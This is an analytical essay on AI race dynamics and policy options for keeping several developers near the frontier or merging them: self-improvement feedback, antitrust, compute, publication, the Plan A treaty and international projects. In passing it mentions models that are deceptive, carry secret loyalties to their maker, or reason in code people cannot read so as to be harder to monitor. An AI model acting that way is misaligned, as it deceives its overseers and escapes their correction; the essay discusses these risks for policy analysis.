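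Forethought's condition applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the research. They multiply the return to research (essentially r) by how much improvements in AI increase research effort and by how much improvements in algorithms increase AI's capability. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips.

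They calculate that this would require each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual increase has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, so the feedback in September 2026 was about three-fifths as strong as required. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate and think the figure has been rising.

### What would widen a lead?

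AI already does a lot of work inside the leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Neither number measures how much faster research is going, because much of the extra code may be of little value and a day of agent work may achieve less than a day of human work. The 9% estimate is an attempt to measure that speedup.

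A company can also use its best model before anyone else. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote that before its release the Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" and had let his team move some plans forward by six months. He was praising his own company's product, and the plans were for product launches, not research. But early access could plausibly give a company a lead, and this explains why secrecy and automation reinforce each other. OpenAI's rivals could use Astra once it was on sale, but could not have if OpenAI had kept it private.

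Small differences between projects could matter a great deal near the point where the feedback from AI improving AI becomes self-sustaining. In one scenario in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), three secretive developers compete, and only the leader's feedback is strong enough, by a small margin, to sustain itself. The paper doesn't derive its main parameters from data, so it doesn't estimate how likely this is.

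Leads can also grow because better AI brings in revenue, which buys chips, which help to make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can operate within one company even if AI has little effect on the wider economy. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulated such loops and found that they can widen a gap without any self-improving AI, either because users' data improves the leader's product or because the leader's earnings pay for infrastructure that others can't afford.

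RAND's simulations of competing blocs produced two kinds of outcome. In one, technology spreads and early leads fade. In the other, the feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead compounds until the follower can no longer compete. A follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop a leader that has already pulled away. However, companies differ from blocs because investors can finance a company that is behind, so its spending need not depend on its revenue. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, and a year later it had the higher-scoring public model.

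### What would narrow it?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close to them. Some Chinese developers are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

Ideas leak between projects, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, several competitors produced their own within months, some using several times less computing power for training.

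Researchers who change employers also take ideas with them. But this doesn't favour followers much, since the leaders can hire from them too and usually pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Followers probably gain most from training on a stronger model's answers. When developers trained a model with 32 billion parameters on answers from DeepSeek's R1, it scored 73% on a mathematics competition, against 80% for R1 itself. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29%, so a small model can't learn everything R1 can do. Epoch AI guesses that the technique can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but probably not close it.

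All of these forces are likely to weaken as AI takes over research. If a follower still needs seven months to reproduce an idea while the leader's research runs ten times faster, the leader will make almost six years of progress at the old pace in that time. The follower's own AI could speed up the copying, but only if it is good enough. Fewer human researchers will know the leader's methods and be able to share them or take them elsewhere. And if the leader keeps its best model internal, followers can't train on that model's answers.

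Physical limits apply whether or not the leader shares its work. If training a new model takes three months and nobody can shorten that, a follower three months behind is one generation behind, however clever the leader's AI researchers are. Forethought doubts that this limit would hold. If better algorithms made training 30 times more efficient, a developer could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time.

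Experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of models. Most of the rest went into experiments. Thousands of additional AI researchers would have to share the same chips, although better algorithms would let each experiment use less computing power. A shortage of chips slows the leader, but it slows a follower with fewer chips even more, so it helps keep projects level only if they have similar amounts of computing power.

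Progress could also come in spurts that let followers catch up. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI can improve only one of two processes needed to train a model. If each accounts for half the cost, AI could at most halve the total. The leader would then stall until it found a way to improve the other process, and a follower a few months behind could reach the same point.

A leader may be further ahead in some areas than in others. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve much faster at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and parts of mathematics, than at other valuable work. A hacker can easily check whether an attack on a test machine has worked, so the leader might pull ahead in hacking before it does in, say, military strategy. An early gap in hacking would be bad for a government that relied on a second company's AI to defend its networks.

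### Does the leader try harder?

The size of the gap also depends on how hard each company works to change it. Economists call it *increasing dominance* when the leader invests more than the follower and pulls away. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) studied when this happens in a two-firm industry. Their model includes several effects, but the industry tends to move towards the state where the firms' combined payoff is higher.

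Suppose, as an invented example, that two level firms undercut each other until each earns 10, whereas a firm that is clearly ahead earns 50 and its rival nothing. The leader loses 40 if the follower catches up, but the follower gains only 10. The leader therefore has more reason to spend on research, and the gap widens. If customers valued variety and two level firms could earn 30 each, the leader would lose only 20 from being caught and the follower would gain 30, so the follower would have more reason to spend.

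Let L be the leader's payoff, F the follower's, and E what each gets when they are level. The leader has more at stake than the follower when L − E is greater than E − F, or equivalently when L + F is greater than 2E. Price wars between similar AI models make E small, which favours increasing dominance.

Fear of domination has the opposite effect. In the first example, if a firm that fell behind expected to lose 100 rather than earn nothing, catching up would be worth 110 to it, while staying ahead would be worth 40 to the leader. The leader would have more at stake only if it valued dominating others almost as much as they feared being dominated. The fear may help keep projects level, but it does so by making followers race.

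Followers can also overtake a leader, which economists call *leapfrogging*. *Is AI like disk drives* cites research, including work by Reinganum in 1983 and Lerner in 1997, in which firms behind the leader may innovate more. In the disk drive industry, the company with the highest storage density at any time could take customers from the others, but the leader did not necessarily try hardest to innovate.

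One explanation is that a leader's new product replaces its own old one. If the leader earns 50 today and a better product would earn its inventor 60, the leader gains only 10 from inventing it, while a follower with no sales gains 60. The argument is weaker if the leader expects a rival to make its old product obsolete soon anyway, and AI developers have good reason to expect this.

So far, technological leads have tended not to last. OpenAI overtook Google, which had seemed unassailable to Musk, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, later overtook OpenAI. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a companion article to the RAND report of the same name, describes how Britain once dominated machinery and America semiconductors, until others imitated them and further gains became harder. But in all these cases humans did most of the research, and the leader did not have many times more researchers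 than everyone else.

Automated research would reduce the follower's chance of making the next breakthrough. If every AI researcher were equally likely to make it, the follower in the accelerating toy example would have a one-in-three chance after four months, when it has 2 researchers against the leader's 4. After seven months, with 16 against 128, its chance would be one in nine.

### Will training costs leave room for more than one firm?

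Even if research never accelerated, frontier AI might become so expensive that only one company could afford it. Economists call an industry a *natural monopoly* if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. AI has some features of a natural monopoly, because a developer pays for research and training once and can then sell the result to any number of customers.

According to Forethought's 2024 note, costs need not reduce the number of projects to one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, a second project can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its costs. By the same reasoning, revenue of R can support R/C projects that each cost C.

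The rule is too generous if C means only the cost of the final training run. If OpenAI's 2024 proportions are typical, a model whose final run costs $1 billion needs about $10 billion of research and development computing in total. Two independent projects would need about $20 billion, not $2 billion. A follower can save money by copying, but Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu still spent much more on experiments than on final training runs.

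The rule also assumes that a second project would not reduce total revenue and would get an equal share of it. Suppose a sole developer would earn 300 after paying for the computers that serve its customers, and each project must spend 100 on research and training. Under the rule, the market could then support three projects. But if competition between just two lowered prices and cut the total to 180, each would get 90 and lose money. The second project would also get only 90 if the total stayed at 300 and the leader kept 70% of it. If customers saw no difference between the two products, a price war could leave neither firm with any money for research.

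The leading companies don't currently pass the test either. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $27 billion and, judging by their reported operating losses, combined costs of about $38 billion. Their combined revenue was about 1.4 times the average cost of one company, which by Forethought's rule leaves room for one project at this level of spending. The test is too harsh here, because both companies are spending on future models that they expect to bring in more revenue, and competition between them raises their spending. Still, present sales don't cover the second project, so it depends on investors who expect future returns.

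User data might add to the pressure towards monopoly. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that AI models at first improved mainly on public text, which favoured competition, but now learn more from human feedback and synthetic data. In the paper's economic model, the company with the most customers improves fastest beyond a certain threshold, and the industry then tends towards a natural monopoly. This effect does not seem to be overwhelming yet, since ChatGPT's early popularity did not protect OpenAI from Anthropic.

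Forethought gives further reasons why a second project might survive. Markets don't always eliminate duplication, competition may produce enough innovation to make up for it, and antitrust law discourages monopolies. Google can also subsidise its AI with advertising revenue for as long as its owners are willing.

However, a second company can survive without staying at the frontier. Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers can compete by selling cheaper models instead of the most capable ones. A company might make a good profit this way with AI a year behind the leader's. Its customers would pay less for everyday work, but a government could not rely on its AI for defence against the leader.

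## What could governments do to keep several projects near the frontier?

If a lead tends to grow, or if the market has room for only one frontier company, projects will stay level only with outside help. Governments could buy from several suppliers, let rivals agree on a slower pace, block mergers, guarantee computing power, or make the leader share its models or research. Many governments can already block mergers, but most of the other policies would need new laws, and one would need a treaty with China.

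### Blocking mergers

In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company from buying all or part of another if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. Regulators measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. This sum equals 10,000 divided by the effective number of firms. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the sum by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800.

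Shares of computing power give an idea of how the test might apply to AI, though they aren't market shares. For the five American developers at the end of 2025, the sum was about 2,200. If Google bought Anthropic, it would rise by 2 × 25.8 × 19.4, or about 1,000 points. Even a merger of the two smallest, Meta and xAI, would add more than 300. A regulator who accepted this measure could therefore challenge any merger among the five. The law also allows challenges to purchases that would leave the sum unchanged, such as Amazon buying Anthropic, but the regulator would need a different argument.

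Blocking a merger does not narrow the gap between projects or keep a bankrupt company in business. American courts may let a company buy a failing rival if no other buyer would harm competition less. If there were several bidders, the government could insist on one without its own frontier project. The risk from racing depends on how many projects there are. In Gan's main results, adding a third project raises the risk a lot, but adding a fifth does not raise it further.

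Companies can also combine without a formal takeover. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its models. Britain's competition authority treated the deal as a merger but allowed it. The same year, the authority decided that neither Amazon's nor Google's investment in Anthropic qualified for a merger investigation.

A stricter government could bar investors from owning part of two frontier developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia would each have to give up their stake in either OpenAI or Anthropic. This would make the two companies more independent of each other, but they would lose some of the few investors who can afford to finance them. OpenAI still spends far more than it earns. A milder rule would let investors keep both stakes but bar them from voting, sitting on either board or seeing either company's plans. It would not stop a cloud company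 from cutting off a developer's access to its computers.

### Guaranteeing computing power

To prevent that, a government could forbid cloud companies from cutting off a frontier developer without a court order. Google then couldn't lawfully cut off Anthropic in a crisis unless a court approved. The rule would have little effect on the gap, racing or theft. Its main drawback is that a supplier may need to act within minutes if a developer loses control of its AI. The law could make an exception for emergencies, but a supplier plotting against its customer might then falsely claim an emergency.

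Helping a follower catch up would cost far more. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that America's biggest technology companies would spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2% of the country's GDP. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) noted that governments were already investing in domestic computing power and subsidising access for some sectors, but these public programmes are tiny by comparison. Germany's Jupiter, one of Europe's largest public supercomputers, has about 24,000 AI chips, which give it roughly 4% of the computing power that xAI, the smallest of the five American developers, had at the end of 2025.

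Mid-sized countries could pool their computers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that together they could probably train frontier models within a few years, though they would need much more investment to keep up after that. Such a project would be a better safeguard against domination by the American government than a sixth American company, because no American president could take command of it, although it would still depend on American consent for its chips.

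Subsidised computing power also gives a follower the means to race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that beyond a critical number of firms, giving each firm more resources makes AGI more dangerous. A government could attach conditions to its subsidies, such as a minimum share of computing power for safety research and strong protection against theft. It could easily enforce these conditions by stopping payments to projects that broke them.

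### Making companies sell the models they use

In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra objects that keeping AI companies level makes an AI takeover harder to prevent, because "a tighter race means less slack to do alignment and control". A company can spend five months fixing a deceptive model and keep its lead if it is six months ahead, but not if it is three weeks ahead.

Cotra also thinks parity is hard to engineer precisely. Suppose a regulator wants to close a three-month gap by giving the follower more chips. The regulator must first measure a lead that the leader may be hiding. If the data centre for those chips takes two years to build, takeoff may be over before it opens, or the follower may already be in front.

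Cotra is more interested in a rule that would let anyone buy any model that an AI company uses internally, with a third party checking that companies comply. The leader's customers would then have the same AI as its staff, so the companies would not have to be equally advanced. Rivals could also use the model in their own research and perhaps train on its answers, which would help them catch up. A company that had to sell its best research tool to its competitors would gain less from being first and have less reason to race.

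The rule would give little protection if the model on sale were secretly loyal to its maker, so Cotra suggests also requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise.

The sales rule would also have to cover volume and price. Otherwise, a company could comply and still keep its advantage by running a million copies of a model itself while selling outsiders enough capacity for a thousand, or by charging a price that nobody would pay.

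Dangerous abilities are a harder problem. If a new model can design viruses, selling it to anyone who asks would be reckless, but the law would bar a company from running a model it doesn't sell, even to test its safety. The law could exempt testing and restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted buyers. But a chief executive who wanted exclusive access could then describe almost any use as testing.

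No country has such a rule, and American policy in 2026 has often worked against the idea. When the government restricted GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, Cotra's rule would have required OpenAI to stop using the model too. The AI Futures Project wants governments to adopt a looser version soon, which would limit the gap between internal and public models. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the group's broader programme but supports this limit.

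### Selling rivals a weaker model

Forethought has proposed giving outsiders cheap access to models near the frontier, and selling rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the leader's *effective compute*. Effective compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a model with a tenth of that compute is like the leader's model from a year earlier. If takeoff makes progress ten times as fast, the same model is only about five weeks behind. The sale would therefore hold the gap in capability steady while the leader accelerated. At that faster pace, a rival that stayed three months behind in calendar time would fall to about a three-hundredth of the leader's effective compute.

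At today's pace, a policy of selling weaker models would add little. Moonshot's Kimi lags the best public closed model by 93 days. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that lag means Kimi has more than half the leading model's effective compute, and Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights. The policy would matter more if developers stopped publishing weights, or if the leaders' unreleased models pulled far ahead of everything on the market.

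A buyer could keep using the model if the leader turned hostile, as with open weights. But each additional buyer would give thieves another place to steal it from. The leader could also plant a secret loyalty in the weights, and every rival that built on them might inherit it. Buyers could at least examine the model's internal workings, as the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game did. The leader would keep its best model to itself, so it would have more time for safety work than if its rivals had fully caught up.

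Courts have enforced similar sharing before. A 1956 antitrust settlement required AT&T, which dominated the American telephone system, to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, to most other firms without charge. Sharing model weights is different because the buyer has to keep them secret, while patents are already public.

### How publication could end the race

Publishing research would do more to keep rivals near the frontier than selling a weaker model, because they would learn how to build the next one. In Gan's model, publishing would also remove the incentive to race.

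V is how much the danger falls if every project takes a month longer, and r is what a project loses by getting its payoff a month later. Three projects that do their research in secret each accept another month of delay only if V is at least 8.3%.

Now suppose that all three publish every capability finding at once and so work from the same knowledge. Extra research that would have brought one project forward by a month now brings all three forward by a third of a month. The project that does it gains r/3 and adds V/3 to the danger. It gets no head start, because its rivals advance just as far. The thirds cancel, and each project slows down until

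V = r

which is the same condition as under a common rule on speed.

| Arrangement for three projects | Lowest V at which a project accepts delay (% a month) | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret research, with a prize for speed | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Secret research, with no prize for speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
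| Immediate publication | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Publication works better than removing the prize for speed because each project also has to consider all the danger its research creates, not just a third.

Real publication would fall short of this in three ways. With Gan's numbers, a three-month delay in publishing findings would multiply a project's odds against a rival by 1.25. Companies would have a reason to speed up again if they kept any research private, and they would be most tempted to withhold their most valuable findings. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also read whatever was published.

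The model also assumes that projects with the same knowledge advance together. In practice, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips could read about a new training method but lack the computing power to use it. Gan's condition determines only how much research the projects do in total. One project could do nearly all of it while the others copied, and the others would be poorly prepared if that project later stopped publishing.

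### A treaty to slow down and publish

*AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) recommends publishing AI research as part of a much larger agreement. The plan is written as a story with dates, meant as a recommendation and not as a forecast. In the story, America and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They make AI research public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

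The authors think that people will probably lose control of AI if the present race continues. Even if people keep control, a tiny group could for some months control "the world's only army of superintelligences". The authors don't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down unilaterally.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the treaty would work even if the two governments didn't trust each other. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so the governments could restrict sales to licensed customers and send inspectors to the factories. Sales records and electricity use would reveal where most existing chips are, and the Plan A project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of them. They would move these chips to licensed data centres, where each country's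 auditors could inspect the other's work. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop.

The two countries would then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would keep training and selling AI below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop rising at about the level of the best human experts, and AIs at that level would work on alignment. Each country could destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own as a result. The project calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*.

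The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement, proposes that companies develop AI only in special research data centres that log all activity. Anyone could ask to see the code, the experiments and the AI's written reasoning. Anyone could also buy computing time there, with the same access as a frontier company's researchers. Model weights and much of the training data would stay secret. Separate data centres would run the finished models for customers.

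To protect the weights, the research centres would be limited to sending out about one megabyte of data a second, and a public record would keep a copy of everything they sent. The limit would not be enough by itself, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could be sent in less than 12 days. Alexander writes that smuggling out the weights would take decades, but that would require far larger models or a thief who could use only a small part of the connection. Security would therefore depend largely on whether anyone noticed stolen weights in the public record.

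Followers would catch up because they could read the leaders' algorithms and would have more time to apply them. Leaders would also have less reason to take risks. For example, a company hoping for an advantage might now train its AI to reason in a code that people can't read. Under the plan, competitors would see the method immediately, so the company would make its AI harder to monitor without gaining an advantage.

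Publication would also make a secret loyalty much harder to hide, because outsiders could check the record of how a company trained its model. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such record when they tested each other's models. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra calls transparency the "beating heart" of the plan, since it is the main way the countries would work out what to allow.

Unlike subsidies for followers, Plan A is meant to narrow the gap and reduce racing at the same time. Nothing like it exists. Vice President JD Vance read the group's previous scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but that is weak evidence that the US would sign a treaty based on its sequel.

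### Would both countries sign, and could they settle disputes?

The transparency plan predicts that the leading companies and much of the American executive branch would oppose publication. The companies would give up their main advantage over competitors, and the government would show American research to China.

China might not want the treaty either. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts America's lead in AI at perhaps eight months and says China is ahead in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. China's leaders may not believe they are losing, so they may see no need for such intrusive inspections. One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, America would have more reason to want a deal. That is plausible, but both countries have to want a treaty at the same time.

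The critic mainly objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until both agree to a ban. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at the other's mercy without first agreeing how to resolve such disputes. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI had become dangerous. The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but thought the plan would improve on the present situation even without one.

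Monitoring would also give governments enormous power over ordinary users. According to the critic, the plan limits unrecorded AI use worldwide to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. That is less than 2% of the computing power the five American developers had at the end of 2025. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which are the hardest for a government to take away from its opponents.

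The author answered that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI. The author added that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with much more private use. Dropping the ban would make the plan a better safeguard against domination. Another reader objected that America and China could agree to keep the inspections but abandon the privacy rules. The transparency plan similarly accepts that its protection against secret loyalties would fail if the two governments colluded.

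### Would publication help secret projects?

A reader responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make control of large data centres useless. The reader wanted governments to restrict AI research to people with security clearances, much as they restrict knowledge of nuclear weapons.

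Plan A tries to reduce this danger by steering progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms. Another participant asked how secrecy would save the treaty if such an algorithm appeared anyway. If only the American and Chinese governments knew it, each could run it without the other noticing. The reader replied that secrecy would mainly provide more time. So the disagreement is partly about whether the time gained by not publishing would be worth more than public scrutiny of the research.

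The *AI 2040 transparency plan* very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under full publication. The estimate falls to 47% if researchers work inside guarded sites and auditors release edited reports, and to 14% if researchers cannot leave the sites or send out any information. The plan still favors full publication, on the view that bad regulation is a greater concern than secret projects and that outside experts would catch mistakes that officials and company staff missed.

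Leaks matter because of the 1.5% of chips that the governments might not find. Alexander reports that the project calculated that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage with those chips. But if the country learned of algorithms ten times as efficient, it could do with them what previously took 15% of the chips. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

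The treaty might also collapse. Alexander notes that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The risk of collapse is the main reason the plan aims to finish by 2040 rather than later. If the treaty broke down in 2034, dozens of companies would be near the frontier, with nothing to stop them from racing. One company would be less likely to dominate than today, but there would be more competitors and perhaps more chances of losing control of an AI.

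### Can small developers afford the rules?

Strict safety rules can reduce the number of projects. Suppose audits and protection against theft cost every frontier developer $500 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, while a newcomer with $1 billion in revenue would spend half. The newcomer might sell itself to a larger company rather than pay.

Lawmakers often regulate small companies more lightly. For example, California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because thieves could steal a very dangerous model from a small company that had bought the leading developer's model weights.

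A government could instead apply the same standard to all equally dangerous models and help small developers meet it. Forethought suggests that the American government might provide strong security for several projects, or that research might make such security cheaper. Plan A's research centres would go further, because a newcomer could rent computers in a building that was already guarded and audited. But the governments that controlled the site could shut the newcomer out.

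## Would a single well-governed project be better?

A government could merge the frontier projects into one and write strict rules for it, instead of trying to keep several evenly matched. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project secretly built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The commission wanted to race, but the best argument for a merger is that a single project would be freer to slow down.

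### The case for merging

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single project in June 2024, in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that Western companies would merge, more or less "voluntarily", into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

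A merger would let a country use its whole lead for safety. Suppose three American companies are a month apart and the best Chinese company is a month behind the last of them. If the leader finds signs of deception in its new model and stops to investigate, an American rival will catch up in one month. A merged project would have three months before the Chinese company caught up.

Pooling computing power could lengthen that lead. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, the five largest American developers together had about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that increase would equal about six and a half months of progress, though the project would gain it only once.

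In the main scenario of Gan's model of racing, merging three competing projects into one cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. A lone project has nobody to beat and bears all the danger it creates, so it goes as slowly as three projects would under a common rule. But this assumes the merged project has no foreign rival. If the three projects are two American companies and an equally advanced Chinese one, merging the American pair leaves two projects, and the risk falls only to 53%.

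Advocates of merging also want one heavily guarded site, because a lead helps little if a rival steals the model. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier company. Aschenbrenner thinks that a private company probably couldn't withstand an all-out Chinese effort to steal its model, and that security alone is nearly enough reason for a government project.

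Aschenbrenner also doubts that regulation could keep up with a fast takeoff. In one of his examples, a project has ambiguous signs of misalignment and is considering a three-month delay when it learns that China has stolen its model and is racing ahead. Someone would have to decide within days. He wants that person to answer to an elected government, because he expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in the world.

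*AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

### Hadshar and Davidson's comparison

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one Western project with several in a note that Forethought published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They expect a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project could still compete, and the alternative to a merger might be several well-regulated companies rather than an unrestrained race.

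A merger could make the race with China better or worse. A longer lead would give America less reason to hurry, so speeding up early could let it go more slowly later. But China might merge its own developers in response. If it pooled the chips of four equal companies, its largest project would have four times as much computing power as before, the same proportional gain as America's. China might also try to slow America down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

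Bureaucracy could also slow the merged American project, and the project might innovate less without competitors. A reader of the note added that teams with the same computing power can progress at very different rates, depending on how well they are managed. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China could find it politically hard to pause, even with a long lead.

The effect on power is clearer. Merging the projects would remove the rival experts who might expose a plot. It would also weaken the pressure to sell good AI to everyone else and tie the remaining project closely to the government. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is therefore that centralisation is "probably net bad". They call this guess very uncertain, and they advise anyone who is very confident that centralising would be good to be less confident.

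Their verdict depends partly on how dangerous they think misalignment is. They put the chance of a catastrophe from it at under 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. As an invented example, suppose a merger would remove a third of the misalignment risk but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the misalignment risk at 9% would reject the merger, because it would remove three points of risk and add five. Someone who puts it at 60% but agrees about everything else would accept the merger, because it would remove 20 points.

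Hadshar and Davidson list other ways they could be wrong:

- The government may be unable to secure several projects, or to regulate them well enough to prevent a harmful race.
- China may lack the chips to respond to a merger.
- Someone may find a reliable way to limit a single project's power.
- A good version of one project may become politically possible while the available versions of several are bad.
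- A merger may be inevitable, in which case the only choice is between better and worse ones.

They assumed it was "pretty feasible" to regulate the harmful effects of racing between Western projects. That now looks less feasible, because the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Chinese companies' small share of the world's AI computing power also makes China less likely to match a merged American project, although Moonshot has stayed about three months behind the best public models despite that disadvantage.

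### One trainer, many sellers

Hadshar and Davidson think the design of a project matters more than whether there is one or several. They suggest limiting a single project to safety testing and *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training a model. The project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. A more detailed version, from the online discussion of the note, would include more than five such companies and ban the central project from selling services or lobbying politicians.

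If only the central body could train larger base models, Western companies would have no race to do so. Customers would still have several suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares a similar arrangement to nuclear power, in which one guarded plant enriches uranium and ships it to licensed power stations. Inspectors would have to make sure licensed companies did not copy the model or retrain it to be dangerous.

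This plan looks weaker now than in 2024, because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning after pre-training. If the companies did this later training, they could still race on it, and if the central body did it, the body would have finished AI agents rather than only pre-trained models for others to develop. Even the original plan let the body build AI agents for its own research, so its staff would have the country's best AI research agents before anyone else.

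As with the sale of weaker models to rivals, every company's product might inherit a secret loyalty from the base model. The companies would also depend on one supplier, and if it cut them off, none would be ready to train a replacement model.

### Sharing control with allies

Belfield proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading companies. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which several countries share the costs and Lockheed Martin is the main contractor. Belfield ranks three options on seven qualities: this partnership, a project run by companies and a project run by a single country.

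| Who runs the project | Best of the three for | Second for | Worst for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Feasibility | Avoiding a race, avoiding conflict, resistance to misuse | Legitimacy, security, safety |
| One country | Security | Legitimacy, safety, feasibility | Avoiding a race, avoiding conflict, resistance to misuse |
| America and its allies | Legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, avoiding conflict, resistance to misuse | Security | Feasibility |

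These ranks are judgements, and the partnership's five first places matter little if it is not feasible. Belfield's reasons are more useful. Other countries might fear that the leader of a national project would use its AI for a surprise attack. The leader of a partnership would have to recruit several governments and companies for such an attack, which would be much harder to do in secret. However, Belfield expects America to make the final decisions after consulting its allies, so their main protection would be the threat to leave.

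The partnership would begin with a pilot project. If the pilot went well, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by getting priority or exclusive access to the best chips. Until then the companies would keep racing, and a takeoff that began in the next few years might be over before the partnership was ready.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project in which allies would have formal votes. It is modelled on Intelsat, which a group of countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members could carry out other training runs above a set size only with the project's approval and checks that the resulting AI could not meaningfully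 automate AI research.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the eight other founders would split 15%, and all countries that kept to the rules would split 10%. Other members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what limits to set on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The founders, including the United States, would together have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed. If one founder with an average share refused, the United States would need votes from non-founders.

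The arithmetic leaves a loophole, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all of the last 23% and only voting shares counted, America would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and would need no ally's votes. The founders' consent would be the only remaining check, but the draft treaty in the same document leaves out the rule requiring it.

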